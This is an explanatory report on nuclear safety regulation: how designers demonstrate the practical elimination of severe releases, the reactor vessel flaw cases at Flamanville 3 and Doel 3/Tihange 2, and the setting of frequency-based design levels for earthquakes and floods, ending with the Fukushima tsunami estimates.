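An applicant may also use the term "practical elimination" to avoid building something. A reviewer should be suspicious if similar plants have equipment for the same accident, or if the argument begins with how rarely the core melts. Reviewers should look most closely at late failures, because designers already know how to control most of them. The IAEA expects the designer to record the options considered and the reasons for the final choice, so a missing record is also a warning sign. It also wants this work to start early in the design, when adding equipment is more practicable.

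Finally, a designer may have dropped a sequence before the list was begun. According to IRSN, designers normally sort events into categories by estimated frequency and set aside those they consider implausible, so nobody studies the consequences of those events or provides equipment for them. IRSN does not accept this for anything that could lead to a large early release, and requires the designer to justify the exclusion openly as practical elimination. To find sequences dropped in this way, a reviewer has to read the record of the early screening as well as the list.

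## Showing that an accident is impossible or extremely unlikely

Once the designer has listed the accident sequences to exclude, the IAEA asks for a separate demonstration for each group, because a bursting vessel, a hydrogen explosion and an open hatch have little in common. For each group, the designer first tries to prove that the accident is physically impossible.

### Proof from the laws of nature

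An accident sequence counts as physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out for that type of reactor. The IAEA doesn't let such a claim depend on operators or on active components, such as a pump that might fail to start or a valve that might fail to open during the accident.

The simplest example, from WENRA, is a crane that can lift a load only 5 metres above the ground and therefore cannot drop it from 10 metres. Proving this requires no data on how often cables snap or drivers make mistakes. WENRA acknowledges that most cases are harder.

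A runaway chain reaction is a more typical case. Neutrons from one fission have to slow down before they are likely to cause another, and in a water-cooled reactor the water slows them. If the power rises, the water heats up and becomes less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons and the power falls again. Hotter fuel also absorbs more neutrons without splitting. The IAEA accepts this negative feedback as proof that a runaway reaction is physically impossible, provided it works for every possible combination of power, pressure, temperature and boron concentration. Boron dissolved in the water absorbs neutrons, and some of it leaves the core when the water expands. If the boron concentration is high, this loss can cancel much of the feedback.

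A slug of water with too little boron needs a separate proof. The designer can show either that the feedback is strong enough to contain the surge or that the plant can't deliver a large enough slug. For example, IRSN suggests limiting the size of the tanks of boron-free water that connect to the reactor's cooling circuit, which limits how much water they can deliver. But the proof covers only the sources the designer has found, and not all sources are tanks. After a small leak, steam can condense in the steam generators and collect in the pipes as nearly boron-free water.

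Whether an accident can be shown to be impossible may depend on the type of reactor. Most water-cooled reactors keep the core in one thick steel vessel, which can stay at high pressure while the fuel melts inside it. A pressurised heavy water reactor holds its fuel in many separate pressure tubes. These would fail soon after the fuel overheated, and the pressure would drop before much of the core had melted. The IAEA therefore treats molten fuel spraying out at high pressure as physically impossible in that type of reactor. The designer of a reactor with a single vessel has to include valves to lower the pressure and has to show that they will open.

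A designer can also make an accident impossible by leaving something out. A storage pool with no pipe or opening low enough to drain it can't lose its water that way. WENRA recommends this approach but warns that claims of impossibility may rest on assumptions, for example that inspectors would have found any crack, and wants the designer to acknowledge those assumptions. The crane proof also assumes that nobody will install a taller crane. The operator therefore has to keep the features behind each proof in place for the whole life of the plant.

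### Proof that an accident is extremely unlikely

The IAEA expects full proofs of impossibility only in very specific cases. For most accident sequences, the designer has to argue that the plant has enough protections, including procedures and training as well as equipment, and that they are robust and independent of one another. The more a protection reduces the probability of the accident, the stricter IRSN's requirements are for its design, manufacture and operation.

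A robust protection works in the conditions of the accident it is designed for. A relief valve inside the containment, for instance, has to open in the heat, steam and radiation of a core melt. Its power supply must be as reliable as the valve, unless the valve can work without power. At Unit 3 of Fukushima Daiichi, workers needed car batteries to open the relief valves. IRSN also requires the proof to hold even under rare and severe external hazards, such as extreme floods.

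The proof can rely on operator actions, although the IAEA wants designers to keep the number of essential ones low. The designer has to show that the operators would have clear information, a usable procedure, suitable training and time to spare. The proof is weaker if someone has to open a valve by hand in a hot or radioactive room. It also has to account for mistakes made long before the accident. For example, a technician may leave a valve shut after maintenance, and nobody may notice until the plant needs it. Operators therefore have to test the equipment regularly and check that the valves are in the right positions.

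The designer also has to calculate what the accident would do. Analysts first validate the computer programs by comparing their predictions with experiments on the same phenomenon. For accidents within the design basis, analysts make pessimistic assumptions, but for severe accidents the IAEA prefers realistic ones. An assumption that is pessimistic about one danger can be optimistic about another. For example, assuming that the containment is full of steam raises the calculated pressure but lowers the calculated risk of a hydrogen explosion.

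Severe accidents are so complex, and the experiments so few, that analysts often can't quantify the uncertainty. Instead they use sensitivity analysis, rerunning the calculation with different inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. They look in particular for a cliff edge, a point at which slightly worse conditions make the consequences much worse.

When the containment is open or bypassed, the designer has to show with high confidence that the core won't melt. This requires at least the usual levels of defence against core melt, strengthened where necessary.

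### Hydrogen, steam explosions and melt under pressure

The accident determines how much of the proof comes from physics and how much from probabilities. For hydrogen explosions, the proof is mostly physics. Boiling water reactors have relatively small containments, which operators fill with nitrogen while the reactor is running so that any hydrogen has no oxygen to burn with. Pressurised water reactors have large containments that hold air, so designers usually install passive recombiners, in which a catalyst turns hydrogen and oxygen into water without a power supply. Designers have to show that the recombiners could handle both the fastest conceivable production of hydrogen and the largest total amount.

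The designer also has to show, through analysis and tests, that the gases mix well enough to prevent hydrogen from building up in one place. Steam complicates this because it suppresses burning but later condenses. Suppose, for illustration, that a containment holds 50 parts steam, 44 parts air and 6 parts hydrogen. If cooling condenses 40 parts of the steam, 60 parts of gas remain, and hydrogen's share rises from 6% to 10% even though no more has formed. The designer therefore has to study the containment both before and after the steam condenses.

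Carbon monoxide from the concrete also changes the concentrations at which hydrogen burns. The IAEA therefore wants the analysis to include carbon monoxide, and suggests using concrete with little limestone to limit the effect. The proof also has to cover where hydrogen might leak, since the hydrogen at Fukushima Daiichi exploded outside the containments.

Steam explosions are harder to put into a PSA. Researchers have studied what triggers them and how much energy they release, but their probability is more difficult to estimate than a pump's failure rate. The IAEA prefers designs that keep melt from falling into water in every conceivable accident. If a core catcher is designed to stay dry until the melt arrives, engineers can check the pipes and valves that might let water in early.

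For boiling water reactors where melt would fall into a pool, the IAEA classes the required proof as a proof of physical impossibility. But the claim is weaker than the one about the crane, because it depends on models of a complicated process, and new experiments could contradict those models.

In direct containment heating, melt sprays out of a vessel at high pressure, heats the containment atmosphere and sets off chemical reactions that release more heat. The usual protection is a set of valves that release steam from the cooling circuit, so that the pressure is already low when the vessel fails. The designer uses deterministic analysis to show that the pressure would fall far enough in time, and must also show that the sudden discharge through the valves would not damage the containment.

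The remaining question is whether the valves will open. Analysts can estimate failure rates for valves and operators' actions, and the IAEA considers ordinary PSA methods adequate here.

In pressurised water reactors, operators usually open the depressurisation valves themselves, because an automatic system could open them by mistake during normal operation and the reactor would lose cooling water. At Flamanville 3, the proof that a high-pressure melt is practically eliminated depends partly on operators opening the valves. IRSN accepts this kind of argument if the operators can't easily misread the situation, can check that the valves have worked, and have enough time.

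Probabilities can also provide much of the evidence that isolation valves will close a pipe through the containment wall, or that the containment's long-term cooling won't fail. To show that a molten core won't melt through the base mat, the IAEA relies mainly on deterministic analysis of the flooded vessel or core catcher. The proof that a reactor vessel won't burst is based on the quality of its materials and manufacture.

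### A worked example with two relief lines

Suppose that a reactor's core melts at high pressure twice in a million years of operation (2 × 10⁻⁶ a year). The reactor has two relief lines, either of which can lower the pressure in time, and each fails once in 100 demands. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

If the two lines fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01). The vessel would then fail at high pressure twice in 10 billion years (2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year).

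In practice, the two lines may share a weakness. According to the IAEA, common-cause failures typically come from undetected mistakes in design or manufacture, mistakes in operation or maintenance, equipment not properly qualified for its conditions, and poor protection against hazards. If 5% of each line's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability of a shared failure is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Each line also has a 0.0095 probability of failing separately, so the probability that both do is 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.00009. The total is 0.00059, nearly six times the figure for independent lines.

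Suppose that both lines open only if an operator recognises the problem and acts, and that the operator fails to do so once in 100 times. The total probability of failure rises to about 0.0106, most of it from operator failure.

The event that starts the accident may also disable the valves. Suppose that a quarter of high-pressure melts start with a loss of the electric power that the valves need. In those cases the lines will fail, however well they did in tests.

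| Assumptions | Probability that both lines fail | Vessel failures at high pressure, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent lines | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5% of failures are shared | 0.00059 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One operator action opens both lines | 0.0106 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A quarter of the melts also cut the valves' power | 0.26 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The equipment is the same in every row, but the last result is about 2,600 times the first. The last result would exceed Finland's limit on the total frequency of releases it considers too large.

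The calculation also shows which improvements would help. Under the assumptions in the third row, adding a third identical line would reduce the total by less than 1%, because most of the remaining risk comes from the operator's action. If better alarms and training reduced the operator's failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the total would fall by about 85%.

Two identical lines provide redundancy, which helps when one of them breaks by chance. Engineers can reduce common-cause failures by making the lines diverse, physically separate and functionally independent. Diverse lines could use valves that work in different ways, so they are less likely to share a design fault. Physically separate lines are in different places, where one fire is less likely to reach both. Functionally independent lines don't share a control signal or power supply. The IAEA accepts that full independence may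 be difficult to achieve, but it wants designers to justify any functional dependence they leave.

The IAEA also wants designers to avoid relying on a safety system late in an accident if the plant has already needed it earlier. Operators may try to save a core by opening relief valves so that low-pressure pumps can inject water. If the core melts because those valves failed to open, the designer can't assume that the same valves will then work 99 times out of 100 to protect the containment, so many designs have a dedicated depressurisation system.

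### What "a high level of confidence" means

The inputs to such a calculation are uncertain. A valve estimated to fail once in 100 demands may fail more or less often, so analysts can give each input a range of values. They then run the calculation many times, drawing a value from each range, to get a spread of possible frequencies. The mean is the average of these frequencies, and the 95th percentile is the value that 95% of them fall below.

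The following table compares two invented designs. Their estimated frequencies for an accident sequence have the same median (the value with half of the results on either side), but the second estimate is far more uncertain. Suppose the regulator allows this sequence a frequency of up to 10⁻⁷ a year.

| | Well-understood design | Poorly understood design |
|---|---|---|
| Median frequency per year | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
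| Mean frequency per year | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 95th percentile per year | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The figures assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Both designs have a mean frequency below the limit, but the 95th percentile for the poorly understood design is three times the limit, and there is about a 13% chance that its true frequency is above the limit. A regulator might accept from the mean estimates that both accidents are extremely unlikely, but have high confidence in this only for the well-understood design.

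WENRA asks the designer to evaluate the uncertainties in the data and methods, and to match the evidence to both the estimated frequency and the confidence in that estimate. Neither WENRA nor the IAEA specifies a percentile, so a regulator who asks for the 95th percentile is applying one possible interpretation of the requirement.

A percentile also covers only the uncertainties that the analysts included. If they leave out a flood or model steam explosions incorrectly, the range can be narrow and still miss the true value. The designer needs other grounds for confidence, such as experiments, safety margins and protections that don't share a weakness. IRSN wants applicants to research, where possible, how severe conditions would have to be before nothing could limit the consequences, such as how fast the chain reaction would have to accelerate during a surge. The designer can then compare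 this threshold with the worst case the plant could produce.

### Why a low frequency is not enough

Under the Technical Guidelines, WENRA's position and the IAEA's, meeting a cut-off value is not sufficient proof. The Technical Guidelines, as IRSN quotes them, call practical elimination "a matter of judgement" and allow deterministic arguments, probabilistic arguments or both.

IRSN is cautious about using a PSA to prove that something is extremely unlikely, because the models and assumptions can strongly affect the result. In the relief-line example, the estimated frequency ranges from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. An analyst who assumed independence would get the lower figure, which is 500 times below a cut-off of 10⁻⁷, and would have no reason to look for the shared power supply that puts the true frequency above the cut-off.

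An analyst can also divide an accident into variants until each is rare enough to fall below a cut-off. If 20 variants of a hydrogen explosion each have a frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁸ a year, each falls below a cut-off of 10⁻⁷ a year, but their combined frequency is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year. To catch this, the IAEA asks designers who use probabilistic arguments to add up the contributions from all the sequences. The sum must not exceed the target for early or large releases, if the regulator, designer or operator has set one.

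A probability cut-off would also let designers stop looking for improvements too soon. WENRA wants them to adopt any further reasonably practicable measure even if the accident is already very unlikely. For the same reason, the IAEA does not let designers leave out protection for the containment on the grounds that core melts are rare.

### The case for a number

Critics can reply that without a number, nobody knows what "extremely unlikely" means. Modro, Bajs and Lyubarski, in *Defence in Depth and Practical Elimination of Early and Large Releases*, argue that if designers use frequencies in their proofs, regulators must set frequency targets no higher than the existing ones for early or large releases.

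They cite a 2016 IAEA report that considered a frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year achievable for accidents that start inside a plant with the latest technology. They suggest that even this may be too high for practical elimination. If each of 500 reactors had a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, there would be one release somewhere in the world every 2,000 years on average. A target for external hazards would be harder to set.

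Modro and colleagues found no specific guidance or criteria for demonstrating practical elimination, and little experience of doing it. The IAEA's 2024 guide has since described the method in some detail, but it doesn't specify how unlikely an accident must be. Two regulators could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and an applicant may not know in advance which evidence will be sufficient.

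Defenders of judgement can answer that a single number would suit some accidents much better than others. It is easier to calculate how often two valves fail than how often a steam explosion breaks a containment. Modro and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They consider it impractical to quantify every uncertainty in a Level 2 PSA and recommend studying the largest ones separately. They also do not accept a PSA alone as proof.

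Both sides want deterministic and probabilistic evidence, and they differ mainly on whether every claim should also have to meet a published numerical target. The IAEA's check on the total frequency is a good argument for having a target, as Finland's rules already do, because without one there is nothing to compare the total with.

Even with a target, the designer would have to ask whether further improvements were reasonable. The frequency in the third row of the relief-line table, 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year, is less than a twentieth of the Finnish limit. If a clearer alarm and regular practice could reduce the operator's failure rate tenfold at little cost, WENRA would still expect the designer to adopt them.

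## Reactor vessel rupture, where the proof rests on manufacturing quality

A reactor has only one pressure vessel, so a designer can't add a backup of a different kind, as they could for a relief valve. In a pressurised water reactor, the vessel holds water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a pipe breaks, emergency pumps can replace the lost water, but if the vessel itself bursts, it can no longer hold the water they supply. The IAEA adds that a pressure wave or a flying piece of steel could damage the containment at the same time.

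Safety systems are not designed to cope with a rupture of the reactor vessel, so the designer has to prevent it entirely at level 1 of defence in depth. For other large components, such as the outer shell of a steam generator, the IAEA also accepts proof that a rupture would not have unacceptable consequences for the containment.

Some countries make this argument under another name. British engineers call it "incredibility of failure", and French engineers call it "break preclusion", a term they use mainly for the large pipes of the cooling circuit. A reviewer who searches a safety report only for "practical elimination" may therefore miss the argument about the vessel.

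### The evidence required

A vessel bursts when a crack in its wall starts to grow and doesn't stop. To judge whether a crack will grow, engineers compare the stress intensity, which measures how hard the load pulls at the crack's tip, with the toughness, which is the highest stress intensity the steel can withstand. For a crack through a wide plate, the stress intensity is σ√(πa), where σ is the stress and a is half the crack's length. At a stress of 200 megapascals (MPa), a 10-millimetre crack gives a stress intensity of about 25 MPa√m, and a 40-millimetre crack gives about 50 MPa√m.

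Vessel steel can have a fracture toughness well above 100 MPa√m when hot, but it is brittle when cold, and its toughness can drop towards 20 MPa√m. Neutrons from the core gradually raise the temperature at which the steel turns brittle. The worst moment for an old vessel may therefore come when emergency pumps inject cold water while the pressure is still high.

The IAEA asks for evidence on each of these points:

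| Subject | What the designer has to show |
|---|---|
| Material | The steel has the most suitable composition |
| Defects | The metal is as free of defects as possible |
| Tolerance | The metal can withstand the defects that remain |
| Growth | Engineers know how a defect could grow |
| Operation | Design and operating practice limit fatigue, corrosion, embrittlement, sudden cooling and excess pressure |
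| Leaks | Instruments watch for leaks whenever the reactor is under pressure |
| Inspection | Checks during manufacture and throughout the plant's life would reveal defects or ageing |

The designer needs evidence that the vessel has few defects and that it can tolerate any that inspectors miss. Leak detection gives a warning only if a crack leaks before it grows long enough to burst the vessel. The evidence also has to cover the most demanding situations the vessel could face, and the manufacturer has to apply established technical standards rigorously.

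### What a record without failures can prove

No power reactor's vessel has ever burst, but this record is too short to support the claim that rupture has been practically eliminated. If vessels rupture at a frequency of f per vessel-year, the chance of seeing no ruptures in N vessel-years is about e⁻ᶠᴺ, which falls to 5% when fN is about 3. A higher frequency would probably have caused at least one rupture by now, so the 95% upper bound on the frequency is about 3/N.

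With roughly 430 reactors running each year, the world total has grown from 8,700 reactor-years in 1999 to about 20,000 in 2026. This overstates the number of vessel-years because some reactors, such as those with pressure tubes, have no reactor pressure vessel. Using 20,000 vessel-years gives an upper bound on the rupture rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per vessel per year, or one rupture in about 6,700 vessel-years.

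The bound is 300 times Finland's limit on large releases, so it cannot show that vessel ruptures alone stay within that limit. Showing that from operating experience would require 6 million vessel-years without a rupture, which would take about 14,000 years to accumulate at the present rate. The record also combines vessels of different ages and steels, so it provides little evidence about any particular vessel.

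The IAEA therefore suggests supplementing the evidence on quality with probabilistic fracture mechanics, so that the probabilistic part of the argument is not limited to event trees or to failure rates from past ruptures. Analysts again use ranges of values, here for quantities such as the toughness of the steel and the stress left in a weld, and calculate how often the stress intensity would exceed the toughness.

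Suppose, for illustration, that during a sudden cooling the stress intensity at a crack averages 25 with a standard deviation of 5, and the toughness averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15. If both follow a bell curve, the crack starts to grow in about one such event in a million. If the standard deviation of the toughness is 20 instead, it starts to grow in about one in 7,000. The average toughness is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the weakest steel in the vessel, which engineers usually know least about.

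### Too much carbon at Flamanville 3

The Flamanville 3 reactor vessel has a removable lid, the closure head, which is more than 5 metres across and weighs about 100 tonnes. Révolution Énergétique's *L'EPR de Flamanville entre officiellement en phase d'exploitation* dates its manufacture at the Creusot Forge works from 2006. At the end of 2014, the manufacturer, Areva NP, disclosed that the steel in the head and the vessel's rounded bottom had an abnormal composition.

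The problem was carbon, which tends to concentrate in one part of a large ingot as it solidifies. Too much carbon makes steel harder but less able to stop a crack. Areva could not cut up the vessel, so it ran chemical and mechanical tests on similar forgings. The forgings had more carbon than expected, according to NucNet's *ASN Will Allow Flamanville 3 EPR To Begin Operation With Existing RPV* (2017). Areva then began a test programme to show that the steel was still strong enough for every operating situation, including accidents.

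France's nuclear regulator, the Autorité de Sûreté Nucléaire (ASN), accepted this argument in October 2017. It found the mechanical properties of both parts adequate, as World Nuclear News' *ASN gives final opinion on Flamanville EPR vessel* reported. A year later, ASN authorised the vessel on several conditions:

- EDF had to run a test programme to follow how heat ages the steel in the carbon-rich zone.
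- EDF had to carry out special inspections while the plant was in service.
- EDF could use the existing head only until the end of 2024.

Both parts had the same anomaly, but ASN set a time limit only for the head because it could not confirm that the special inspections were feasible there. ASN considered the steel strong enough, but it did not accept good test results as a substitute for the inspections.

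ASN based the deadline on manufacturing time, reasoning that a new head would take about seven years to make and could therefore be ready by the end of 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator says Flamanville 3 is safe to start*. EDF at first hoped to avoid the replacement by proving that regular maintenance would be enough, as World Nuclear News' *EDF 'aims to prove' Flamanville 3 reactor cap can stay* reports.

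Construction then fell further behind. The 2018 decision had assumed that the reactor would start in autumn 2019, but by 2023 EDF was planning for early 2024. ASN (2023) allowed the old head to stay in use until the first refuelling outage. The delay shortened the head's working life, which would have been about five years under the original plan. The reactor first reached a chain reaction in September 2024 and was due to stop two years later.

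EDF applied in July 2024 for permission to replace the head and added to the application in March 2026, according to ASN's successor, ASNR (2026). The reactor reached full power on 14 December 2025. Boursorama's *L'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* reported that EDF had scheduled the first full inspection to begin on 26 September 2026 and last about 350 days. Crews are to fit the new head during this outage. The bottom of the vessel will stay in place, subject to the inspections and ageing tests.

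### Thousands of flaws at Doel 3 and Tihange 2

The Belgian reactors Doel 3 and Tihange 2, run by the utility Electrabel, had been in service for about 30 years when inspectors found a more widespread defect. In June 2012 they scanned the Doel 3 vessel with ultrasound, looking for cracks just under its lining, a fault known from the French plant at Tricastin. They found none but recorded several thousand other signs of flaws in the steel. A second scan found more deeper in the wall, and in September inspectors found similar flaws, though fewer, at Tihange 2.

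In *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015), Belgium's Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC) considers hydrogen flakes the most likely explanation. These are small internal cracks that form when hydrogen is trapped in a cooling forging. They lie nearly parallel to the surface of the wall, so the pressure in the vessel mostly pulls along them and does little to open them. If the flakes date from manufacture, the two vessels had contributed about 60 years to the world's failure-free record while containing flaws that nobody had taken into account.

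Both reactors stayed shut while Electrabel prepared its safety case. In January 2013 the regulator responded with 16 requirements, which FANC's *Doel 3 and Tihange 2 issue International Review Board Final Report* (2015) reproduces. Electrabel had to meet 11 of them before restarting the reactors, while the other five could wait until the next refuelling outage. One of the 11 was a pressure test of each vessel, during which instruments had to record no new or growing cracks.

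FANC (2013) had listed the ultrasonic method and the properties of the steel among its open issues. FANC authorised the restart in May 2013, before Electrabel had fully qualified the method for this kind of flaw or tested how radiation affects steel that contains flakes. These were two of the five questions that FANC allowed to stay open until after the restart.

In February 2014 technicians cut open a block of flaked steel and found that the ultrasonic measurements had underestimated the size of many flakes. In March, samples from the same forging, a steam generator shell that Areva had rejected, turned out much more brittle after irradiation than the existing formulas predicted. Electrabel shut both reactors about two months before their planned outages.

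### The second assessment

Electrabel improved the ultrasonic method and scanned the vessels again. The new scan detected about 60% more flaws than the 2012 scan and recorded larger sizes, mainly because the method was more sensitive. When analysts compared the two scans at the same settings, FANC found no evidence that the flaws had grown.

The regulator then asked nine international specialists about the brittle samples. Eight had no major concerns and judged the rejected forging to be an anomaly, partly because it had unusual strength and a troubled manufacturing history, though nobody had identified the cause of its behaviour. Electrabel nevertheless added the extra embrittlement to its predictions for the vessels. On that basis, FANC put the highest temperature for the onset of brittleness after 40 years at about 116 °C, below the limit of 132 °C.

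According to FANC, the majority was confident mainly because the stress intensity at nearly all the flakes was below the lowest toughness such steel can have. Irradiation doesn't reduce that minimum, so for those flakes it hardly matters how brittle the steel becomes.

This reasoning depends on the flake measurements and stress calculations being correct, which the specialists had assumed. The ninth member disagreed, arguing that the steel might be weaker where flakes were dense, that the calculations left out stresses remaining from manufacture, and that ultrasound might not measure the angles of the flakes accurately enough.

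The regulator also commissioned an independent check from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States. ORNL reviewed the safety margins and did its own calculations with different software. It found that four flaws failed the first, simplified test, whereas Electrabel had found 37 using a criterion twice as strict. All of them passed a more detailed analysis. ORNL concluded that both vessels would withstand every accident in the design basis "with ample margin". But the regulator had excluded the ultrasonic measurements from ORNL's task, so ORNL also took the map of flaws as given. The Belgian inspection body AIB-Vinçotte reviewed the measurements separately.

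Walter Bogaerts of KU Leuven and Digby Macdonald of the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different objection. They argued that hydrogen from the cooling water could collect in the flakes, build up pressure and enlarge them. A group of Belgian experts heard both sides and consulted three more specialists, two of whom Bogaerts had recommended. FANC then ruled out this mechanism. It considered repeated loading the only thing that could in theory make the flakes grow, and expected its effect to be small.

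In November 2015 the regulator let both reactors run until they were 40 years old. It required another scan at the end of the next operating cycle and at least every three years after that. The dispute continued after the restart, and *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS*, from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, still described the origin of the flaws and their lack of growth as claims by Electrabel. The reactors closed in 2022 and 2023, as Belgium's phase-out law required.

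### Accepting the claim before the evidence is complete

Regulators often approve equipment before all tests are finished, and another protection is usually available if the equipment fails. If one diesel generator is faulty, the plant still has others. The reactor vessel has no backup, so from June 2013 to March 2014 the safety of two reactors depended on incorrect estimates of flaw size and on an embrittlement prediction that Electrabel had not tested on flaked steel.

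The Belgian regulator, FANC, has a reasonable defence. Its requirements exposed both errors, and the reactors stayed shut until it had reviewed the consequences. The margins were large enough to absorb the corrections. FANC reports that even with the flakes, the vessel's calculated collapse pressure was more than 1.5 times the design pressure. Its technical experts, Bel V, acknowledged that the flakes had reduced the margin but found that what remained met the code. The French regulator can also point out that it required tests before the reactor started, and that the steel passed.

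These margins held in calculations and in tests on samples. The pressure test showed that the Belgian vessels could carry a load, but it did not reproduce a sudden cooling of an embrittled wall, which nobody would try on a working reactor. The case for restarting in 2015 was much stronger than the one in 2013 because outsiders had repeated the calculations and technicians had cut open about 100 real flakes to check the ultrasound. Electrabel could have cut open flakes before the first restart if the regulator had insisted on it.

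A regulator also has fewer options once a vessel is finished. It can accept the vessel, restrict its use or reject it, and a replacement takes years. ASNR has since said that it wants to oversee the manufacture of such equipment earlier, so that deviations aren't found too late. For the first reactors of the next French design, the EPR2, it reviewed the design of the major components before manufacturers began production.

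## Setting design levels for earthquakes and floods by frequency

Unlike the quality of a reactor vessel's steel, the strength of an earthquake is beyond anyone's control, so designers can only choose how severe an event the plant must withstand. European regulators want that choice to reflect how often such events happen. They take this approach to external hazards in general, meaning natural or man-made events that start outside the plant.

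### From a list of hazards to a design level

WENRA's 2013 report sets out the method for new plants. The designer starts by listing every external hazard that could affect the site. WENRA's generic list includes earthquakes, tsunamis, solar flares, fog and infestations, and the designer adds any hazards specific to the location.

The designer then drops hazards that can't physically threaten the plant, such as a tsunami at a site far inland, and hazards rarer than a preset frequency. WENRA's *Guidance Document Issue TU* (2020) gives the example of an ice sheet forming at a site on the Mediterranean. As with practical elimination, WENRA doesn't accept a frequency cut-off as the only argument for dropping a hazard. The designer also has to keep common events, such as spring tides, on the list because they can make a rarer event worse.

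For each remaining hazard, analysts estimate how often events exceed each level of severity. Suppose floods at a site rise above 3 metres once in 100 years, 4 metres once in 1,000 years and 5 metres once in 10,000 years. A designer working to a frequency of once in 10,000 years would use conservative methods to protect the plant against a 5-metre flood.

WENRA revised its reference levels, its agreed requirements for existing plants, in response to Fukushima. Its members committed to adopting the new levels by 2017, according to WENRA's *Handbook on Reactor Safety* (2014). The current version, WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2020), limits the frequency of exceeding the design basis to 10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 10,000 years. It also requires every plant to withstand a ground acceleration of at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity, even where shaking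 that strong is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

Several WENRA countries require a lower frequency for man-made hazards, and some do for natural ones. For new plants, WENRA also wants designers to use a lower frequency to select "rare and severe" hazards beyond the general design basis, and to study them. WENRA doesn't specify that frequency, so the designer has to state and justify one. Hazards within the design basis must not lead to a core melt. Designers study the rare and severe ones to show that early or large releases are practically eliminated, and this analysis can be realistic instead of pessimistic.

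### What once in 10,000 years means

If the chance of exceeding the design level in any one year is p, the chance of exceeding it at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year and a 60-year plant life, this is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰, or 0.6%. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the chance is 5.8%.

The chance is much greater for a large group of plants. If 100 sites have independent hazards and every estimate is correct, the chance that at least one site will have an event beyond its design level within 60 years is still 45%.

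An event that exceeds the design level doesn't necessarily melt the core, because conservative design leaves some margin. But if a plant failed just above its design level, this hazard alone would cause core melts at a frequency of about 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times INSAG-12's target for new plants for all causes combined. WENRA therefore wants operators to check that an event slightly worse than the design basis can't lead directly to severe fuel damage.

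### Why the estimates are weak

Records are usually much shorter than the return periods analysts want to estimate. Suppose a coast has 400 years of records with no large tsunami. By the rule used above for reactor vessels, the 95% upper bound on the frequency is 3/400 a year, or about once in 130 years. This is 75 times the frequency that WENRA allows for the design basis. Analysts can extend the record with geological evidence, such as sand that old tsunamis left inland, or with data from similar regions.

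They also have to choose a model to extrapolate from the record. In the flood example, the records might show only that floods exceed 2 metres once in 10 years and 3 metres once in 100 years. The 5-metre design level comes from assuming that the height rises by 1 metre each time the frequency falls tenfold. If the height instead rises by 50% each time, the flood that happens once in 10,000 years is 6.75 metres high. Both models fit the records exactly. WENRA expects designers to allow for this uncertainty by using a value above the median estimate.

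Hazards can also occur together. Suppose extreme rain and an extreme storm surge each happen on one day in 100 years. If they were independent, they would fall on the same day about once in 3.7 million years, and a designer could ignore the combination. But if half of the extreme surges come from storms that also bring extreme rain, the two happen together once in 200 years. Earthquakes and tsunamis are also linked. The 2011 earthquake lowered the ground at Fukushima Daiichi by about 0.66 metres before the waves arrived.

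A natural hazard can also disable several protections at once, as the flood does in the event tree example, and it can affect every reactor on a site. In 2011 the earthquake and tsunami affected 14 reactors at four sites. The IAEA notes that most safety assessments had counted equipment shared between reactors as additional redundancy, because they assumed that only one reactor would have an accident.

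### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima Daiichi

The IAEA's study of the accident gives the successive estimates of the tsunami height. Heights at the site are measured from a port reference level about 0.7 metres below mean sea level.

| Year | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Water level recorded after an earthquake in Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
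| 2007 | Scenario published by Fukushima Prefecture | About 5 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m in front of the reactors, up to 15.7 m elsewhere on the site |
| 2008–2009 | Trial calculation based on an earthquake in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | 13.1 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m |

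TEPCO took the 1966 figure from Onahama, a port 50 kilometres south of the site, and added no margin for larger events that the records might have missed. Common practice abroad was to assume an earthquake stronger than any on record, at the closest possible point to the plant. The natural ground at the site was 30 to 35 metres high, but TEPCO excavated it to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and put the seawater pumps at 4 metres. The IAEA attributes the excavation mainly to the cost of pumping cooling water uphill.

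The 2002 method was more sophisticated. Engineers simulated many possible tsunamis, varying details such as the depth and angle of the fault, and designed for the worst one. TEPCO ran 145 simulations. But the method used past earthquakes to specify which parts of the sea floor could produce a tsunami, and it left out the part of the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima. Varying the details of each listed source could not account for a source missing from the list.

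The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, had proposed (in 2002, according to TEPCO) that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. In its 2008 trial calculation, TEPCO applied this proposal using a model of an 1896 earthquake that had struck more than 100 kilometres to the north and caused a tsunami of up to 38 metres. The calculated wave reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, well above the ground around the reactors.

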